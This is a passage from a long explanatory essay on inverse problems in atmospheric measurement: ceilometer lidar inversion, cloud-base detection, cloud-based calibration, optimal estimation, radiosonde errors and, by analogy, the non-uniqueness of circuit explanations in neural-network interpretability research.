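where the integral now runs from r up to R. The instrument constant cancels, because it multiplies every X. The user has to supply α(R), but everything in the denominator is positive, so it cannot pass through zero. As the calculation moves down, the integral grows and the guess matters less.

The difference is large in a uniform haze. If the calculation starts at the bottom with an extinction 10% too high, the estimate reaches three times the true value after an optical depth of 1 and becomes infinite soon after. If it starts at the top with twice the true value, the error falls to 7% over the same optical depth. The error shrinks less when there is less to attenuate the light. Over an optical depth of only 0.1, a value that starts 100% too high is still 69% too high. In clean air, users therefore often place R where they can assume there are no particles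 and calculate the scattering from air molecules.

A stable inversion can still give the wrong extinction. Klett (1985), in *Lidar inversion with variable backscatter/extinction ratios*, tested his method on fog and low cloud at Meppen in Germany, where balloon-borne counters had measured the droplet sizes. He used those sizes to calculate the true extinction and the resulting lidar signal, then inverted the signal, giving the method the correct value at the top. With a fixed lidar ratio, the method overestimated the extinction in the lowest 250 metres by nearly a factor of ten. Letting the ratio vary with extinction brought the profile much closer to the truth, but Klett had fitted that relationship to the same Meppen data, so an operator with only a lidar would not have had it.

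The 1985 paper also contains a sign error in the version of the formula that includes air molecules. Speidel and Vogelmann report that another researcher noticed it in 1986 but that hardly anyone has mentioned it since, although many groups have corrected it. In clean air above a mountain site, the wrong sign produced errors of more than 100% and impossible negative backscatter, which would make most users check their code. In hazy air near the ground, it produced errors of up to about 25%, or 18% over a shorter path, but every value still looked plausible. They suspect that a user who found such a discrepancy when comparing results with another lidar would blame the instrument.

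More elaborate lidars avoid assuming a lidar ratio by making a second measurement. Some separate the light scattered by molecules from the light scattered by particles. Since the amount of molecular scattering is known, any shortfall in the molecular signal reveals the extinction. The CL61 only helps narrow down the plausible lidar ratios, by measuring how much the polarization of the returning light has changed. Round droplets barely change it but dust and ice crystals do, so the measurement helps identify the type of particle.

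### Where does a cloud begin?

An airport mostly needs the height of the cloud base, and finding it depends more on the shape of the profile than on its exact strength. The World Meteorological Organization defines the base as the lowest zone where the change from clear air or haze to droplets or ice crystals causes a "significant change" in the profile. It does not put a number on "significant", so manufacturers choose their own rules.

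Suppose a ceilometer records these values at the bottom of a cloud:

| Height | Backscatter (10⁻⁵ per metre per steradian) |
|---|---|
| 290 m | 2 |
| 300 m | 8 |
| 310 m | 20 |
| 320 m | 28 |
| 330 m | 15 |

Different rules can put the cloud base at different heights without any of the readings being faulty. Taking the first backscatter value above 5 puts the base at 300 metres, taking the steepest increase puts it at about 305 metres, and taking the peak puts it at 320. A pilot might prefer a rule based on visibility, such as the first height where it falls below 1,000 metres, the usual definition of fog. Visibility is roughly 3/α, so with the lidar ratio for droplets this rule requires a backscatter of about 16, which puts the base at 310 metres.

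Real instruments differ by more than this. The Dutch weather service, KNMI, tested two CHM15k ceilometers beside its older LD40 at Cabauw in the winter of 2014–15. De Haij, Apituley and colleagues report in *Transition towards a new ceilometer network in the Netherlands* that the two models recorded similarly shaped profiles in low cloud, but the CHM15k put the base 30 to 40 metres lower in the examples they examined. Its software placed the base where the signal was still rising, whereas the LD40's placed it at or near the peak.

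KNMI compared the CHM15k and LD40 ceilometers with a 213-metre tower that carried visibility sensors at seven heights. The team estimated the cloud base from the tower as the midpoint between the lowest sensor with visibility under 1,000 metres and the sensor below it. In 1,858 one-minute records, this estimate fell between the sensors at 80 and 140 metres. For those records, the two CHM15k instruments gave average cloud bases of 124 and 123 metres, and their readings were within that layer more than 80% of the time. The LD40's readings averaged 160 metres and were within the layer 20% of the time.

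This favours the CHM15k, but only under that definition of a cloud. De Haij and colleagues call the 1,000-metre threshold arbitrary and did not test others. A stricter threshold, such as 300 metres, would generally have raised the cloud base measured at the tower, bringing it closer to the LD40's reading. The sensors in the upper part of the tower were also 60 metres apart, which is more than the difference between the two ceilometers' readings.

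Instruments of the same model agree much better. Looschelders, Christen and colleagues (2025), in *A field intercomparison of inter-instrument variability*, ran six CL61s side by side and found a median difference in cloud base of 7.3 metres between units. This is Regnault's comparability again, and it has the same limitation, because six units that share a rule will also share its bias. For example, in the journal version, *Inter-Instrument Variability of Vaisala CL61 Lidar-Ceilometer's Attenuated Backscatter* (2025), the units' warnings of rain or snow agreed well with one another but did not closely match rainfall at the ground.

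### Above the cloud, and in fog, rain and haze

Thick cloud blocks the light that a ceilometer needs to measure anything higher up. *THOR* (Cahalan, McGill and colleagues) gives the conventional view that lidar pulses do not penetrate far beyond an optical depth of about 2, where less than 2% of the light would survive the round trip. *Atmospheric boundary layer height from ground-based remote sensing* (Kotthaus, Bravo-Aranda and colleagues, 2023) reports that the signal in liquid cloud often disappears within a few hundred metres of the base. The profile above that point contains only noise.

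Above the height where the signal fades, the correct entry is "no data", as with a sodar's missing echo, because the sky there may be clear or may hold another 5 kilometres of cloud. These gaps also bias long-term averages, because a ceilometer records high cloud only when no thick low cloud is in the way. If the two tend to occur together, as they do when a weather front passes, the averages will include too little high cloud. A ceilometer also cannot measure the thickness of a deep cloud, because the height where the signal fades depends on the laser as well as the cloud.

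In fog the cloud starts at the ground, so there is no base above the instrument to find. The overlap correction is also largest in the lowest part of the profile, where some ceilometer models have other errors. Hopkin and colleagues therefore discard CL31 cloud returns from below 200 metres when they calibrate the instrument.

Rain and snow scatter light below the cloud and weaken the return from its base. In rain, the LD40 often reported no base at all, leaving gaps in a continuous layer. KNMI filled these gaps with the instrument's estimate of *vertical visibility*, how far up one could see, which is a different quantity from cloud height. The CHM15k at first often reported a base that was too low in moderate or heavy rain, so Lufft supplied new detection software during the trial. With this software, the instrument failed to report a base in fewer than 0.25% of the one-minute records with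 rain or snow. KNMI had required a reported base in at least 95% of cases of moderate or heavy precipitation, but an instrument could meet this requirement while reporting the wrong height.

Threshold rules can mistake dense haze for cloud, because it can return as much light as a cloud's edge. Even when the backscatter is the same, a pilot's visibility can differ. Smoke with a lidar ratio of 50 removes 2.7 times as much light per metre as droplets that return the same amount of light to the instrument, so visibility is 2.7 times shorter.

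### Using clouds to calibrate the signal

Rules that depend only on the shape of the profile work even if the instrument constant is wrong, but other uses need calibrated values. For instance, weather services can calculate the attenuated backscatter expected from a forecast of Saharan dust and compare it with the ceilometer's profile. This uses the forward model and avoids inversion, but Hopkin and colleagues say it requires a calibration accurate to about 10%.

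Thick liquid cloud, which blocks the view of everything above it, is a convenient reference for this purpose. O'Connor, Illingworth and Hogan (2004), in *A Technique for Autocalibration of Cloud Lidar*, showed that the total return from such a cloud can be predicted without knowing how dense it is. Since α = Sβ, a thin slice of cloud with optical depth dτ contributes dτ/S of backscatter, weakened by exp(−2τ) on the round trip. Adding up the slices until no light is left gives

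total = (1/S) ∫ exp(−2τ) dτ = 1/(2S).

A dense cloud produces a tall, narrow peak and a less dense one produces a low, wide peak, but the area under both is the same. For droplets, which have a theoretical lidar ratio of 18.8 steradians, that area is 0.0266 per steradian. The area reaches 98% of this value by an optical depth of 2, so the cloud does not have to be extremely thick.

Droplets scatter much of the light forwards, and some of it stays in the beam and still contributes to the return. To correct for this, operators divide the expected total by a factor, usually between 0.7 and 0.85. If the factor is 0.8, the total should be 0.033. An instrument that records 0.024 is reading too low, so the operator multiplies its output by about 1.4.

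Hopkin and colleagues turned this into an automatic procedure for the UK Met Office. Much of their work was on rejecting unsuitable clouds. Haze below the cloud has a higher lidar ratio and lowers the total, which makes the correction too large. Broken cloud that lets light through has the same effect, as does a very low cloud whose return saturates the detector. Drizzle has a lower lidar ratio and makes the correction too small. The procedure discards profiles in which haze supplies more than 5% of the total, or in which the peak is less than 20 times as strong as the signal 300 metres above and below it. It also checks that neighbouring profiles agree and that the ceilometer's window is clean.

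At Middle Wallop in southern England, the procedure found enough suitable cloud on 320 of 574 days. The correction factor, averaged over 90 days at a time, was 1.40 and varied by less than 2%. Water vapour absorbs some light at the CL31's wavelength, so the procedure used data from a weather model to adjust for it. Without that adjustment, the factor would have appeared to rise and fall by about 12% over the year. In Gibraltar, only two days between mid-May and mid-September were usable, partly because there was too little cloud and partly because dust collected on the window.

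Steady calibration values show that the instrument is not drifting, but their absolute level still depends on the lidar ratio of 18.8, which is uncertain by about 4%. Hopkin and colleagues also compared nine pairs of neighbouring ceilometers that used different wavelengths, and describe their agreement as independent validation. The agreement is good evidence against errors that affect only one ceilometer model, such as a poor correction for water vapour. But they had calibrated both instruments in each pair with the same lidar ratio, so the comparison would not have revealed an error in that ratio.

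The method can still catch faults that an instrument's own diagnostics miss. Two Met Office ceilometers needed unusually large corrections even though their reported laser power and window condition were normal, which suggested an unknown malfunction. Le and colleagues studied four CL61s over three years and found that most of these early units lost a lot of laser power. The software normally compensates by scaling up the signal. Calibration against atmospheric targets showed that the software on the unit at Lindenberg, Germany, had stopped adding compensation once the power fell below 40%, so the reported backscatter was too low. Another unit lost signal because its window had fogged up on the inside.

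### A sharp edge in the wrong layer

Ceilometers can also measure haze to estimate how far pollution spreads upwards. On a sunny day, warm air rising from the ground mixes the lowest kilometre or two of the atmosphere, and haze fills this mixed layer. The air above usually contains much less haze, so the backscatter drops sharply at the top of the layer. Software can look for the steepest drop and report its height as the depth of the mixed layer.

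Around sunset the ground cools and the deep mixing stops. A new, shallow layer forms near the surface, but the afternoon's haze stays above it in the *residual layer*. The steepest drop in backscatter may still be at 1,500 metres while smoke from evening traffic and chimneys mixes through only the lowest 200 metres. The higher figure is correct for the top of the haze, but anyone who uses it to estimate pollution will assume the smoke is mixing into 7.5 times as much air as it really is. Kotthaus and colleagues warn that these evening errors can be as large as the depth of the boundary layer, the part of the atmosphere that the ground directly influences.

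A stronger signal does not mean the software has chosen the right layer. Some researchers have graded the quality of each estimate by the steepness of the drop, which makes sense for the top of the boundary layer as a whole. At night, though, the old edge at 1,500 metres is often sharper than the new one at 200, so the wrong estimate would get the better grade. Agreement between instruments does not rule out this error either. The six CL61s that Looschelders and colleagues compared had a median difference of 0 metres in mixed-layer height, but all six could also have agreed if the software had chosen the residual layer.

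Kotthaus and colleagues divide the task into *detection* (finding the edges in the profile) and *attribution* (deciding which layer each edge belongs to). They describe a comparison of five methods on three ceilometers in which the detection methods often agreed and attribution caused the most uncertainty. Results from different methods agree best in the afternoon, when the mixed layer fills the whole boundary layer and there are fewer edges to confuse. Checking a method only in the afternoon therefore doesn't test how well it attributes edges when there are more of them.

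Newer programs use more than one profile at a time. Many follow a layer through the day and reject sudden jumps, and some also limit how fast it can grow or use a weather model to estimate when mixing starts and stops. These priors work less well when the wind brings in dust or smoke from elsewhere, because the haze then changes for reasons unrelated to local mixing. Several studies found that even on ordinary mornings the haze edge rose as much as two hours later than the mixing did, probably because particles from the ground need time to form a clear new boundary.

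A Doppler lidar can measure the mixing more directly, from the up-and-down motion of the air. Researchers define the top of the mixed layer as the height where the variance of the vertical wind speed falls below a threshold. Published thresholds range from 0.04 to 0.16 m²/s², and the choice matters most in the late afternoon and evening, when the turbulence fades gradually and has no sharp upper edge.

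## When does a signal fail to settle what produced it?

Ceilometer users have to assume a lidar ratio, and sodar users have to assume that the same wind blows through every beam. Problems like these have a common form, which mathematicians write as

y = Kx + e.

Here x is the state and y is the signal, each written as a list of numbers. K is the forward model. In the simplest case, it is a table of weights for how much each part of the state adds to each part of the signal. The last term, e, is noise.

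### No solution, many solutions or an unstable one

*Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems* (Haltmeier and Hwang, 2026) lists three ways an inversion can fail: no state fits the signal, several states fit it, or a tiny change in the signal can cause a huge change in the answer. A problem with any of these faults is called *ill-posed*.

Suppose the air has two layers, with 4 units of some gas in the lower one and 10 in the upper one, and an instrument measures only the total, 14. Other pairs also fit this total, such as 10 and 4 or 7 and 7. Now add a second instrument that also measures the total but reads 13 because of noise. No pair adds up to both 14 and 13, and the second reading still doesn't show how the gas is divided between the layers. In the lecture notes *Atmospheric Remote Sensing*, Rodgers (2001) points out that a problem can in this way have both too many equations and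 too few.

The solution is unstable if the second instrument is only 1% more sensitive to the lower layer, and so measures 1.01 times the lower amount plus the upper amount. Without noise it reads 14.04. Subtracting the total of 14 and dividing by 0.01 correctly gives 4 units in the lower layer. If it reads 14.14, an error of less than 1%, the same calculation puts all 14 units in the lower layer and none in the upper one. The ceilometer inversion that works upwards from the ground fails in much the same way.

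Researchers can mistake an unstable solution for one that is not unique. Arp (2026), in *The State of the Earth*, studied PROSAIL, a model of how vegetation reflects sunlight, which researchers invert to estimate plant properties from satellite data. Arp expected several sets of properties to fit the same observation but found only one. Noise in the observations was probably the main reason there had seemed to be more. The distinction matters because averaging repeated measurements reduces noise but cannot separate two layers that affect the signal only through their sum.

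The *null space* is the set of changes to the state that leave the signal unchanged. In the two-layer example, these are the changes that move gas from one layer to the other. Counting measurements does not reveal how large the null space is, or how much of the state is almost as hard to detect. Rodgers's notes describe infrared measurements of carbon monoxide in which 894 readings constrain the amounts at only 30 heights. Most of the readings repeat each other, and once noise is taken into account, they supply only about 2.5 independent pieces of information.

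### Optimal estimation with two layers

Clive Rodgers, an Oxford physicist, tells students in his notes that nobody can solve an ill-posed problem as it stands, so they must first add assumptions that make it well-posed. He is known for *optimal estimation*, a method that states the assumptions as a prior with a variance, then finds the state that best balances the prior against the signal.

In the two-layer example, let the prior be 5 units in each layer with a variance of 4, and let the noise in the measured total have a variance of 1. If the layers hold a and b, the method minimises

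(14 − a − b)²/1 + (a − 5)²/4 + (b − 5)²/4.

The first term penalises a poor fit to the signal, and the others penalise departures from the prior. Because the formula is symmetric in the two layers, both estimates must exceed 5 by the same amount, d. The expression becomes (4 − 2d)² + d²/2, which is smallest when d is 16/9, or about 1.78. The estimate is therefore about 6.78 in each layer.

This answer is the same whether the true amounts are 4 and 10, 10 and 4, or 7 and 7. It is nearly right in the last case and wrong by about 3 units per layer in the others. The estimated total is 13.56, which is close to the measured 14 because the prior uncertainty in the total was much larger than the measurement uncertainty. The estimated difference of zero between the layers comes entirely from the prior.

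The error estimates for the total and the difference show this. The measurement reduces the variance of the total from 8 to 0.89 but leaves the variance of the difference at 8. The variance for each layer falls from 4 to 2.2, and a user who sees only the figures for the separate layers might conclude that the instrument had measured both moderately well.

A good fit doesn't show that the estimate is right either. In Rodgers (1990), *Characterization and Error Analysis of Profiles Retrieved From Remote Sounding Measurements*, one requirement for an acceptable estimate is that putting it back through the forward model reproduces the signal to within the expected error. Here the estimate predicts 13.56 and the instrument recorded 14, a gap of less than half the typical noise. With a prior of 3 and 7 instead of 5 and 5, the method would have returned 4.78 and 8.78, which also add up to 13.56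 and fit equally well.

Rodgers's 1990 paper provides a better check, the *averaging kernel*. This is a matrix, A, that shows how much each part of the estimate responds to each part of the true state. Leaving out noise and other errors,

estimate = A × truth + (I − A) × prior,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a perfect instrument, A equals I and the prior drops out. In the two-layer example, all four entries of A are 4/9. One extra unit of gas in the lower layer raises the estimate for the lower layer by 0.44, and it raises the estimate for the upper layer by 0.44 as well.

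Each row of A should peak at the height it is supposed to describe, so Rodgers recommends checking the shape of the rows. The rows here are flat. The sum of a row is a rougher guide to how much of an estimate comes from the measurement, and it is misleading here because 8/9 looks high for an instrument that cannot distinguish the layers at all.

The solution is a different kind of measurement. If a second instrument measures the upper layer alone, with the same noise variance, and reads 10, the estimates become 5 and 9. The true values were 4 and 10, so the prior still pulls the estimates together a little, but most of the difference between them now comes from data.

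Neural networks can replace a hand-written prior. They learn from examples what typical states look like, and often produce more realistic answers than older methods. Haltmeier and Hwang use the word *hallucination* for features that such a network adds without support from the measurements. Some hallucinations contradict the signal and can be detected by putting the result back through the forward model. Others lie in the null space, so they fit the signal perfectly. A network trained where the upper layer usually holds more gas might return 4 and 10, for a total of 14, on a day when the truth was 10 and 4, and the signal would not reveal the error. Haltmeier and Hwang consider such hallucinations unavoidable to some extent, since any method has to fill the null space with something. Maahn, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Estimation Retrievals and Their Uncertainties*, therefore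 urge atmospheric scientists who use such estimates to learn what assumptions went into them.

### Every explanation of a very small network

Researchers who explain neural networks also work backwards from what a network does to the algorithm inside it. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if only one value could have produced the data. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable.

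Researchers trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every possible *circuit*, meaning a subset of the neurons and connections. A circuit passed if it computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit that passed, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 valid interpretations each.

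They also worked in the other direction, starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry out its steps. To test each match, they ran the network on one input, copied the chosen neurons' activations into a run on another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms they tried passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different assignments of steps to neurons.

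The counts include some minor differences. In a second XOR network described by Méloux and colleagues, one valid algorithm amounts to "at least one input is on, but not both" and another to "the inputs are neither both on nor both off". They use the same neurons with the labels reversed, and most people would call them one explanation in two wordings. Some gate interpretations also differ only for combinations of values that no input produces. Other differences are more serious. The step "at least one input is on" fits either of two neurons, so an engineer would look in different parts of the network depending on which version they followed.

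The problem was worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the other. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, presumably because it left fewer spare neurons. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, and the rest of the network was too large to search.

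### The same question in GPT-2

Toy networks might be a special case, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for competing circuits in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Their main test was a standard task in which the model reads a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" and should rank Mary above John as the next word. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. This produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each scored 100% on their own. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the pair. Across 20 searches without the penalty, 6,560 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 20 appeared in every circuit.

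The low overlap makes the circuits look more different than they are. The few connections they share matter a great deal, since a core of 11 was enough to score over 90% by itself. The test is also lenient, because a circuit only has to rank one name above another. Chen and colleagues tried a different search method with each of two goals. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when a circuit only had to get the names right, and by 34% when it had to reproduce GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next token. As with the two layers of gas, extra measurements of the right kind rule out more answers, though here more than one still remained.

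### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis included so many separate tests, with no correction for their number, that some came out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Its experiments apply ordinary probes to networks with random weights, which cannot have learned anything. One set of probes used activations from BERT, an early Google language model, to predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For predicting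 parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

A third experiment tested whether a small model called Pythia-160m represents where places are. It used probes to predict latitude and longitude from the model's activations for place names. The vectors the model assigns to words before its first layer already explained about 45% of the variation. Passing them through layers with random weights reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

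The comparison with the salmon is slightly misleading. A dead fish has no information about the photographs, whereas a random network still receives the words of the review, and different words produce different activations. A probe can therefore correctly identify a review as positive, but it is a mistake to conclude from this that the *model* has worked out the sentiment. The paper distinguishes this error, in which the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about, from the multiple-testing error in the salmon study, which a standard correction would fix.

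The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. An explanation, on this view, is a simplified model that answers certain questions about the network, such as what the output would be if a particular neuron had a different value. Researchers should state which questions they care about, which explanations they will consider and how they score a wrong answer. The best explanation, e, is the one with the smallest average error,

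L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart two answers are. If several explanations tie, the researchers should report all of them, much as Arp proposes for satellite data. They should also compare their result with what the same method finds in altered networks. With 20 random copies, a real network that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/21, just under the usual 5% threshold.

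A small example in the paper shows how interventions can distinguish between explanations that fit the same data. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two neurons, A and B. It outputs 1 if either neuron is 1, so its output equals X. A circuit with only A reproduces this perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. The two are equally simple, so preferring the simplest explanation does not help. But if a researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, leaving only the explanation that includes both neurons. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

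### Are several valid explanations a problem?

One could argue that it doesn't matter much if several explanations fit the same signal. Physicists can describe the same moving body with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying things but make identical predictions. If several explanations of a network all predict its behaviour and allow people to control it, perhaps any of them will do. Méloux and colleagues take this position seriously, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also emphasises usefulness.

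*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the many circuits found for one task are different samples of the same mechanism, so choosing between them matters little. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that required copying a token from earlier in the text. Circuits found with rare tokens looked different from those found with common ones, but each kind worked almost as well on the other's tokens. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the method found separate mechanisms in those models.

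But the reply depends on which interventions people have in mind. In the example with neurons A and B, suppose an engineer wants to switch the output off. The circuit with only A implies that disabling A will do it, but the output stays on because B still works. Both circuits predict the network's normal behaviour perfectly, yet both are wrong about how to stop it. The two-layer estimate has the same weakness. Estimating 6.78 for each layer gives a good enough total but is useless for judging the air someone breathes in the upper layer. Verbal descriptions of activations can also fail in this way, when a false description still allows a good reconstruction.

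A successful intervention can also mislead. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, had Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers by 27% and had a similar effect on new questions, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But this doesn't show that the selected neurons store knowledge about capitals. Giving them the values they took on other capital questions hardly changed anything. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city, which the comparison with random neurons had not revealed.

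Yavuz's other experiment used three models and questions that need two steps. One question about *The Lion King* has the answer Scar, which the model can reach by way of Simba. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and the model then answered "Simba". The same procedure made the intermediate answer outscore the right one in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same to random neurons never did. Some of the effect was disruption, because activations from an unrelated question also removed much of the right answer's lead.

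With only 12 neurons, Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one of the models. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed which answer scored higher, although Yavuz did not check whether the generated text also changed. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less sure of the right answer, a pattern Yavuz noticed only after looking at some of the data. Either subset can push the model towards "Simba", so disabling one may not prevent that answer.

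## How good is the weather balloon as ground truth?

An independent measurement can rule out some of the states that are consistent with a remote signal. For the atmosphere, the obvious choice is a *radiosonde*, a small package of sensors that hangs from a balloon and radios its readings to the ground. Weather services launch more than 800 a day (von Rohden, Sommer and colleagues, 2022, *Laboratory characterisation of the radiation temperature error of radiosondes*). A radiosonde's great advantage is that it is in the air it measures, but its readings also need correcting, and the wind soon carries it away from the instrument it is supposed to check.

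### What does a radiosonde measure?

A radiosonde measures temperature, humidity and usually pressure with sensors in direct contact with the air, but even these readings involve a short step of inference. In the Vaisala RS92, introduced in 2003, the temperature of a thin wire sensor changes the frequency of an electrical circuit. *Reference Quality Upper-Air Measurements* (Immler, Dykema and colleagues, 2010) gives the frequency as about 10,000 Hz, with a shift of roughly half a hertz per degree. The radio transmits it in steps of 0.01 Hz, fine enough to distinguish temperatures 0.02 degrees apart. A factory calibration converts the frequency to a temperature, as the marks on a glass thermometer do for the height of the liquid.

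The software calculates wind from the radiosonde's drift. If its GPS position moves 20 metres east in two seconds, the software reports a wind of 10 m/s from the west. This assumes that the balloon moves with the air, much as sodar measurements assume that the pockets scattering the sound move with it. *Comparing radial velocities of atmospheric lines with radiosonde measurements* (Figueira, Kerber and colleagues, 2011) quotes a nominal precision of 0.001 m/s for winds from the RS92. *Reference quality upper-air measurements* (Dirksen, Sommer and colleagues, 2014) estimates an uncertainty of 0.4 to 1 m/s for the same model. The first figure is probably the resolution of the output, and anyone who used it to judge another instrument would attribute the balloon's errors to that instrument.

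An ordinary radiosonde has no cloud sensor, so meteorologists infer cloud from layers where the relative humidity approaches 100%. They have to choose a threshold, as they do with a ceilometer. Dirksen and colleagues put the uncertainty in relative humidity at up to 6 percentage points, so a reading of 95% could mean cloud or just damp air. A slow sensor also makes the cloud base appear too high. If the sensor takes 10 seconds to respond and the balloon rises at 5 m/s, the error is 50 metres, more than the 30 to 40 metres that separated the two ceilometer models in the Dutch trial.

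### Which instrument is checked against what?

Balloons serve mainly as a comparison for sodars and ceilometers, especially at heights that no mast reaches, and are not the main reference for either. Engineers check sodars mostly against masts. A ceilometer measures range by timing, which a manufacturer can test on a hard target, and operators use thick cloud to calibrate its signal strength.

Knoop, Bosveld and colleagues (2021) illustrate the advantages of a mast in *A two-year intercomparison of CW focusing wind lidar*. They ran a wind lidar for two years at Cabauw, about 290 metres from the 213-metre tower, and found that its average wind speeds differed from the tower's by no more than 0.1 m/s. Two years contain more than 100,000 ten-minute periods, whereas a balloon launched twice a day would have made about 1,500 ascents, passing through each 30-metre layer in six seconds.

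Even a short mast can supply information that is missing from the lidar's signal. This type of lidar measures the size of the Doppler shift but not its sign, so it can't distinguish a west wind from an east wind of the same speed. It uses its own small weather station to tell them apart, but the reported direction was still wrong by 180 degrees about 9% of the time. Using a wind vane at a height of 10 metres reduced this to less than 2%.

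The tower's cup anemometers spin slightly too fast in gusty air. Knoop and colleagues estimate that this effect is 1.5% at 10 metres and 0.3% at 200 metres, but they did not correct for it.

Higher up, a balloon may be the only instrument available that touches the air. On La Palma in the Canary Islands, Osborn, Butterley and colleagues used radiosondes to check an instrument that infers wind from the twinkling of pairs of stars (*Turbulence velocity profiling for high sensitivity and vertical-resolution atmospheric characterisation with Stereo-SCIDAR*, 2017). They also compared both with a weather model. The three gave consistent winds, but the star-based instrument was precise only to about 2.5 m/s, so a smaller bias in any of them could have gone unnoticed.

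### Sunlight, wet sensors and a long string

The reference network for radiosondes is GRUAN, the Global Climate Observing System's Reference Upper-Air Network, which has about 30 sites. Its members must calibrate their sensors against recognised standards, publish every correction and attach an uncertainty to each point in a profile. Immler and colleagues illustrate the problem with secret corrections. Before launch, operators put the RS92 radiosonde in a small chamber, where software adjusted its temperature reading to match reference sensors. The adjustment was typically −0.3 degrees, more than the claimed calibration uncertainty, and nobody could explain it because the software did not show operators the reference readings. When the observatory at Lindenberg, Germany, began checking radiosondes against its own certified thermometer, the initial results agreed to within 0.1 degrees.

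The largest daytime error in temperature comes from the sun, which heats the sensor above the temperature of the air. Passing air carries the heat away, but thinner air removes less of it, so the error grows with height. To measure the error, von Rohden and colleagues put an RS41, the successor to the RS92, in a sealed wind tunnel at Lindenberg and lit it with a 2,500-watt xenon lamp. They reduced the air pressure to that at 35 kilometres and rotated the radiosonde as it spins in flight. The resulting correction averages 0.1 degrees near the ground and about 0.8 degrees at 35 kilometres. A radiosonde does not measure how much sunlight hits it, so the software estimates this with a model of how light travels through the atmosphere.

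Nobody can check the corrected temperature directly, because no instrument can serve as an independent reference during the flight. Instead, von Rohden and colleagues compared GRUAN's corrections with the manufacturer's on 154 soundings. GRUAN's daytime temperatures were less than 0.1 degrees warmer in the lower atmosphere and 0.35 degrees warmer at 35 kilometres, just within the combined uncertainties. But both versions start from the same sensor's readings, so this comparison could not reveal a fault that affected both.

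Humidity is easier to check. A frost-point hygrometer chills a mirror until frost forms and infers humidity from the mirror's temperature. This is a different physical principle from the plastic film in most radiosondes. Dirksen and colleagues found that the two agreed to within 15% in the lower atmosphere, although GRUAN's values were about 5% too dry at night near −40°C. In daytime, GRUAN's values were up to 15% higher than the manufacturer's. About two-thirds of this difference came from GRUAN's correction for sunlight, which warms the humidity sensor and makes it read too dry.

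Sensor lag matters much more for humidity than for temperature. The RS92's temperature sensor responds in less than a second, during which the air around a rising balloon typically cools by about 0.04 degrees. Humidity sensors slow down in the cold, so a radiosonde that leaves a moist layer keeps reporting high humidity for a while. *RS41 GRUAN Data Product Version 1* (Sommer, von Rohden and colleagues, 2021) describes laboratory measurements of this lag down to −70°C. Software can use these measurements to correct the humidity profile, but any error in the assumed lag then becomes an error in humidity. *Intercomparison of the Vaisala RS92 and RS41 Radiosonde GRUAN Data Products* (Simeonov, Dirksen and colleagues, 2021) attributes the largest differences between GRUAN's and the manufacturer's humidity profiles to this correction.

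Clouds also cause errors, because a sensor that leaves a cloud wet cools as the water evaporates. Immler and colleagues report errors of up to 1 degree above clouds. GRUAN's software for the RS92 does not correct this because no suitable method exists, so users have to rely on flags that mark the affected data.

The string between the balloon and the radiosonde adds error to the wind measurement. It has to be long to keep air warmed by the balloon from reaching the temperature sensor. Immler and colleagues cite guidance that 40 metres is enough. A simple pendulum of that length takes about 13 seconds to swing back and forth. If the radiosonde swings 2 metres to each side, its GPS receiver records up to 1 m/s of motion that has nothing to do with the wind. Averaging over a full swing removes most of this, but the balloon rises more than 60 metres in that time, so the wind profile loses detail.

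With these corrections, Dirksen and colleagues give the following uncertainties for the RS92:

| Quantity | Uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Temperature at night | 0.15 degrees |
| Temperature by day, at 25 km | about 0.6 degrees |
| Relative humidity | up to 6 percentage points |
| Pressure | 0.6 hPa |
| Wind speed | 0.4 to 1 m/s |
| Wind direction | 1 degree |

The original temperature targets were stricter, at 0.1 degrees in the lower atmosphere and 0.2 in the stratosphere. Immler and colleagues considered them unrealistic for the instruments of 2010.

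### A balloon does not go straight up

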